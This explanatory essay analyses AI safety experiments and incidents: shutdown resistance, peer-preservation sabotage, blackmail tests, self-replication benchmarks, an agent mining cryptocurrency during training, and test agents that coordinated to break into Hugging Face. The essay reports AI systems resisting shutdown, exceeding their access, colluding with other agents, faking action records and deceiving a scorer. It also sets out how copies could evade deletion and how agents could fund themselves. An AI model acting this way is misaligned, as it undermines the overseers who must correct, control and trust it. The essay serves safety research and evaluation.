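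A trained habit of finishing tasks seems the most likely explanation for the resistance in the maths test. A model whose final goal was to solve the problems would still have a reason to resist after a clear explanation of the shutdown, because the problems would remain unsolved. But the DeepMind team found that a clear explanation ended the resistance. A model that pushes past obstacles out of habit might well stop once it understood that shutdown was the next step and not an obstacle. The result would also fit a model whose final goal was to do what its user wanted. Such a model would be more like Russell's deferential robot than his coffee robot.

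Researchers could separate the first explanation from the second by telling a model that another system will finish its task after the shutdown. A model that resists only to get the task done would then have little reason to resist, but one that has learned in training to finish whatever it starts might resist as before.

Imitation fits the peer-preservation results best. It would explain why the agents wrote about murder, why finality and friendship increased the sabotage, why a routine shutdown reduced it, and why human employees received the same protection. It may also be present early in training. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports rates for one small model that, summed over four kinds of misbehaviour, were 16.3 after it had learned to copy example answers, 17.5 after the next stage and 15.1 at the end. The later stages changed the kind of misbehaviour but hardly affected the total.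 Leading models may develop differently, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's view that later training mostly failed to suppress a tendency that was already there.

Anthropic's success with stories about well-behaved AI is weaker evidence for imitation than it appears, because the stories could have improved behaviour even if imitation didn't cause the original problem. Imitation also doesn't easily explain why models in the maths test became more cooperative when told they would be wiped and replaced, since machines in science fiction often resist when they learn this.

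The experiments also don't rule out an explanation similar to imitation, which is that models have an overextended idea of harm. Kahn lists this among the explanations that the peer-preservation team considered. Companies train models not to hurt people, and a model might apply that lesson to another AI. This would explain Claude Haiku 4.5's open refusals particularly well, and it also fits the replication's result for human employees. Training could correct the overextension without making models less careful about people.

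It is hardest to judge whether the models recognised a test. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* relays an Axios report that critics think models may have realised the peer-preservation scenarios were artificial. Yujin Potter replied that her team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The team also ran some of its scenarios in software that companies use to build real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often moved the other model's weights. Using this software makes the set-up look more realistic, but the scenarios were still invented.

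Anthropic's blackmail test gives some evidence against the idea that models misbehave because they are playing a part. By Chin's account, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. However, the researchers did not control which runs these were, so whatever made the scenario convincing in a particular run might also have made blackmail more attractive. Telling the model that the situation was real in a randomly chosen half of runs would be a fairer test, provided the model believed it. The result also makes a score of zero from a newer model less reassuring, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could score zero and still be less safe in real use.

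In the maths test, the three most capable models resisted shutdown most. In the replication of the peer-preservation study, by contrast, smaller models in one family generally misbehaved more than larger ones, though not at every step up in size. More reasoning before acting increased the misbehaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The maths test probably measures mainly persistence, and the peer tests probably measure something closer to loyalty or misplaced concern. If all these experiments measured a single tendency to preserve AI systems that grew with intelligence, their results should agree more closely.

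This weakens the case for treating the experiments as confirmation of instrumental convergence. But the experiments don't count strongly against instrumental convergence, because most of the tasks were short, and in the survival model an agent with a short project has little to gain from securing itself first. The experiments show that current models can recognise a threat of shutdown and act against it, which an AI with a forty-year project would also have to do. They give no reliable estimate of how often such an AI would try.

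These experiments also provide almost no evidence about the other three links. No model in them planned to build production capacity for a later project, and none had the chance. Tests of whether models can copy themselves or acquire computing resources are more relevant, but a direct test of the second link would need a simulated economy in which a model is given a long project and divides its output each year between the project and new factories. An AI that followed the reasoning in the production model would build factories first only if the project were large.

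## Tests and incidents of AI systems copying themselves and acquiring resources

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to be safe from shutdown would first get a copy of itself running where its makers couldn't reach it. Researchers can test whether a model is able to do this by telling it to try, but the result is evidence only of ability. Evidence about what AI systems would do of their own accord has to come from cases where nobody asked them to copy themselves or find extra resources. A few such cases come from tests, and the most informative ones happened on real computers in 2026.

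### Copying on request

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four abilities that an AI would need to spread on its own: getting hold of its weights, running them on a new machine, finding money or computing power, and keeping the copy running beyond people's control. AISI tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks in a sealed environment, using simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

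In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in 9 groups. This is an easy standard to meet, because a model that succeeds only 6.7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. On the real internet, a failed attempt might alert somebody. An agent with only one attempt at each of four steps, and a 6.7 per cent chance at each, would complete all four about once in 50,000 tries.

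The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up copies that would keep running, and all of them failed the identity check, though AISI expected better image generation to help with that. AISI also saw models report finishing tasks they had never started, or refuse to continue after recognizing the simulation, so some scores may understate what the models could do. AISI treats the benchmark as a way to rule out replication, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate itself. A model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them.

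Palisade Research, which also ran the maths test of shutdown resistance, combined several of the parts in one test. In its paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into a vulnerable test machine and start a working copy there. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. Each figure comes from 36 runs, according to Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs*, an automatically compiled results table. That would mean 2 successes for the older model and 29 for the newer one. With so few runs, the true rates could be about 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent respectively, but the increase is much too large to be luck.

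However, The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen instead, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. After Claude's attacks, the new machine had Claude's instructions and supporting software but ran them on a weaker model. Only the Qwen agents fully copied themselves. One Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the kind of weakness in the target, and a smaller one reached 33 per cent while running on a single A100 chip.

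A successful copy could go on to attack another machine, so the number of copies could grow exponentially, but only if each copy produced more than one other on average. At a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to attack more than three machines before anybody removed it, and those machines would all need to have a suitable chip and be as vulnerable as Palisade's. Claude's 81 per cent success rate would apply only to the first generation, because the copies that made the second would be Qwen.

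Palisade's rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. If Wizwand's counts are right, GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in a third of the rest, so it made a working copy in about 15 per cent of all runs. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts saw the experiment mainly as a sign of where AI hacking tools are heading. The article also cites a 2025 paper arguing that copying alone doesn't make a system dangerous, and that the system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more.

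An agent may not need to move its weights to copy itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files, which hold instructions and memories that a commercial model reads and acts on. The weights of a model with 122 billion parameters, at one byte each, would take up more than two million times as much space. Such an agent could send its files to another computer in a moment and continue running there. But the copy would depend on the company that runs the model, which could close its account. The copy would keep the same goal only if the goal was in the text and not in the weights.

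### What a copy would need in order to last

The remaining obstacles are mostly practical. Albeu, an Albanian news site relaying a TechCrunch report, lists payment, identity checks and steady access to powerful servers. A copy on a hijacked machine has that access only until the owner notices.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI system might earn enough money to pay for its own operation. Dawn Song, who also led the peer-preservation research, is a co-author. The agent would sell its work online, keep the money in a cryptocurrency wallet and spend it on computing. To be self-sustaining, it would need expected revenue that at least matches its running costs.

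That condition also limits how far such agents could spread. If each copy cost $20 a day to run, and customers spent a total of $10,000 a day on the kind of work it can do, the market could support at most 500 copies, however quickly they multiplied. To exceed that number, the agents would have to find new kinds of work, run more cheaply or steal. An agent that pays its costs by working therefore needs human customers as well as people to keep the electricity running.

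ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* argues that nothing on the list needs further research, because a company could already buy each part. This is plausible if a person supplies the account and passes the identity check. It is much less clear that an agent could do this without a person's help, and if a person sets the agent up, that person has made the choice to secure its survival, not the agent.

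Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TechCrunch that an AI may be more likely to copy itself without authorisation inside the company that made it, since the servers and software for running powerful models are already there. METR looked into this with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, in which they pursue goals of their own. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of METR's report, says more cautiously that agents in February and March 2026 "plausibly" had all three but could not have made such deployments very robust. Neither account reports that an agent actually escaped.

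### Unprompted attempts in tests

Apollo Research's tests of a model that Anthropic released in May 2025 produced the closest thing to unprompted copying seen in a test. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes Apollo as finding that the model tried to write self-propagating programs and left hidden notes for later versions of itself, all to undermine its developer's intentions. Apollo reported "instances" of this, which could mean very few. If the model had strong instructions to pursue a goal, as o1 did in Apollo's earlier tests, its behaviour is weak evidence about models in ordinary use.

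When AISI introduced RepliBench, it drew a bolder conclusion from experiments of this kind. It suggested that a lack of ability, not of motivation, might be the main thing preventing replication in the real world, because models seemed able to recognise that independence from people would help with many goals. If that is right, some agents should have begun using their skill at breaking into computers to escape as that skill improved.

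### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to Alibaba reported what looks like a clear case of an AI acquiring resources. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team built and trained an agent, ROME, to carry out long tasks with software tools. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that ROME's behaviour during training set off internal security alarms. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency.

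Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the team as saying that no prompt had called for the connection or the mining. This rules out a direct instruction but leaves the motive open. The agent might have worked out that money would be useful. It might also have picked up mining from the enormous amount of online text about it and tried it as one of many things a computer with graphics chips can do. Training also rewards some odd behaviour by accident, and the mining might have been an example.

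One problem with the instrumental explanation is that the mining took computing power away from training, and it would have helped the agent with its tasks only if the agent could spend the coins on something useful. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the agent kept control of the wallet, whether it ever tried to buy anything, and whether mining became more common as training went on. If the agent mined coins but never tried to use them, the mining would be a poor example of planning. "Freed itself" also overstates what the quoted passage describes, which is an outgoing connection and not a copy of the agent running elsewhere.

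### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave each other messages.

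Cotra and a METR colleague, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* mentions that some agents refused to join.

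The cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the stated weakness did not let anyone break in. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got it, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and ITWeb reports that, by OpenAI's account, the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

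After reading the messages and the agents' reasoning, METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked. Early reports, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said the agents were trying to steal solutions, but many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

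Agents trying to survive would have used the same access differently. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes that these agents did not copy their weights or look for replacement computing power, and ITWeb adds that they earned nothing and held no funds. After Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own systems and kept going until OpenAI began shutting them down on 19 July. They may have had no way to reach their own weights, but they could still have looked for somewhere else to run. This is evidence against AISI's suggestion that only ability was missing, because these agents could break into a well-known company and their reasoning was still about the test.

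The agents did acquire resources, however. They used login details they had found online, ran programs on machines that other people were paying for, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's system. Nobody had told them to seek these things, which were useful to them only as a means to their goal. The breach is therefore good evidence that agents with a narrow goal will take resources that belong to others. It also shows that an agent can acquire resources without trying to preserve itself, although Omohundro and Bostrom list the two together.

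Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their runs while sending useful information to the others. War on the Rocks quotes one that reasoned, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits Bostrom's point that survival matters only as far as it helps with a goal, since an agent that expects to fail whatever it does loses little by stopping. But an agent that wanted only a good score for itself would have had no reason to improve anyone else's. METR found a general inclination to help "peers", which is closer to the results of the peer-preservation experiments than to the coffee robot example.

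The agents' division of labour also has some bearing on whether an AI would build capacity before starting a project. For about a day and a half before the attack, most message board activity went into general-purpose ways of cheating that would have helped all the agents. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs, and others maintained shared tools. In the production model, building first is better for long projects, and an impossible task is the extreme case because no amount of direct work would finish it. The agents gave up almost nothing by building first, so the episode can't show what they would have done with a task they could start at once.

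The agents also did not follow the first step in Yudkowsky and Soares's sequence, which is to avoid alarming people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. Whenever METR saw agents give a reason for altering their records, it was to deceive the automated scorer. The agents showed no sign of trying to hide their reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

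METR had to rely on AI models to read most of the material and could not question the main model involved. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, so it doesn't cover the last six days, and it did not set out to assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra still calls the breach a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one people get. One commenter on her post offers a simpler explanation, that communication and concealment are useful to any system that tries very hard to complete a task. These views are compatible, because agents that pursue only a good score can do serious damage, and agents with a forty-year project could use the same skills to stay running.

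The Decoder reports that Anthropic also disclosed cases of agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. According to URIBurner's summary, 16 per cent of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The goal of passing the test explains these cases at least as well as a goal of independence does.

### "Sovereign agents" and people who want them

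Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie* describes a similar distinction from a 2026 report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Hayum distinguishes the "persistent agents" that attacked real organisations during tests that summer from "sovereign agents", which would secure computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist shutdown.

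Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive. It could receive a task so long or difficult that it never ends. Or it could conclude on its own that continuing to exist was the best way to do its job. The instrumental argument is about the last two, since in the first a person supplies the goal of survival.

Hayum's main existing example is Conway, a platform that launched in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could earn its own existence, reproduce and evolve without people. Since they designed it to do these things, its agents would be following their makers' wishes by paying their own bills. Hayum says that agents' abilities were limited at the time but have improved considerably since.

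Hayum's other claims are projections. He describes a future in which a varied population of increasingly intelligent agents becomes a permanent part of society, attacks essential infrastructure or trains more capable successors, and has no off switch, but he doesn't claim that such a population exists. Several of his eight recommendations would strengthen the obstacles that AISI and others found. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora* reports that these include tougher identity checks and payment rules, limits on releasing models with public weights, and liability for people who build or run sovereign agents.

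Governments may want self-copying agents as well. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes plans for agents that would enter an opponent's network, copy themselves onto other devices there, and erase themselves when finished. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool. The design shows that copying need not reflect a desire to survive, since these agents would multiply to complete a mission and then destroy every copy. The programme could still make survival easier for some other AI if the Army funded a solution to the technical problems and that solution leaked.

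### Copies and hardware

A model that copies itself still depends on people to make chips and run the rest of the production stack. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the entire internet. If a swarm did this, the people who run the power plants and data centres it depends on would have a reason to switch it off.

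Copies protect an AI from some dangers. If an AI has copies on ten machines, and each machine's owner independently has a 50 per cent chance of finding and deleting the copy on it within a year, the chance of losing all ten copies that year is about 0.1 per cent.

If there is also a 5 per cent yearly chance of something that would stop every copy at once, such as a long power failure or a software update that shuts them all out, the chance of losing all ten copies becomes about 5.1 per cent. A hundred copies would lower it only to 5 per cent, and adding more would not reduce it further. If the danger is an update, the AI might be able to reduce it by spreading across more kinds of computer. If the danger is a power failure or a shortage of replacement chips, the AI would need its own power plants and factories, and installing software on other people's machines brings it no closer to running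 those.
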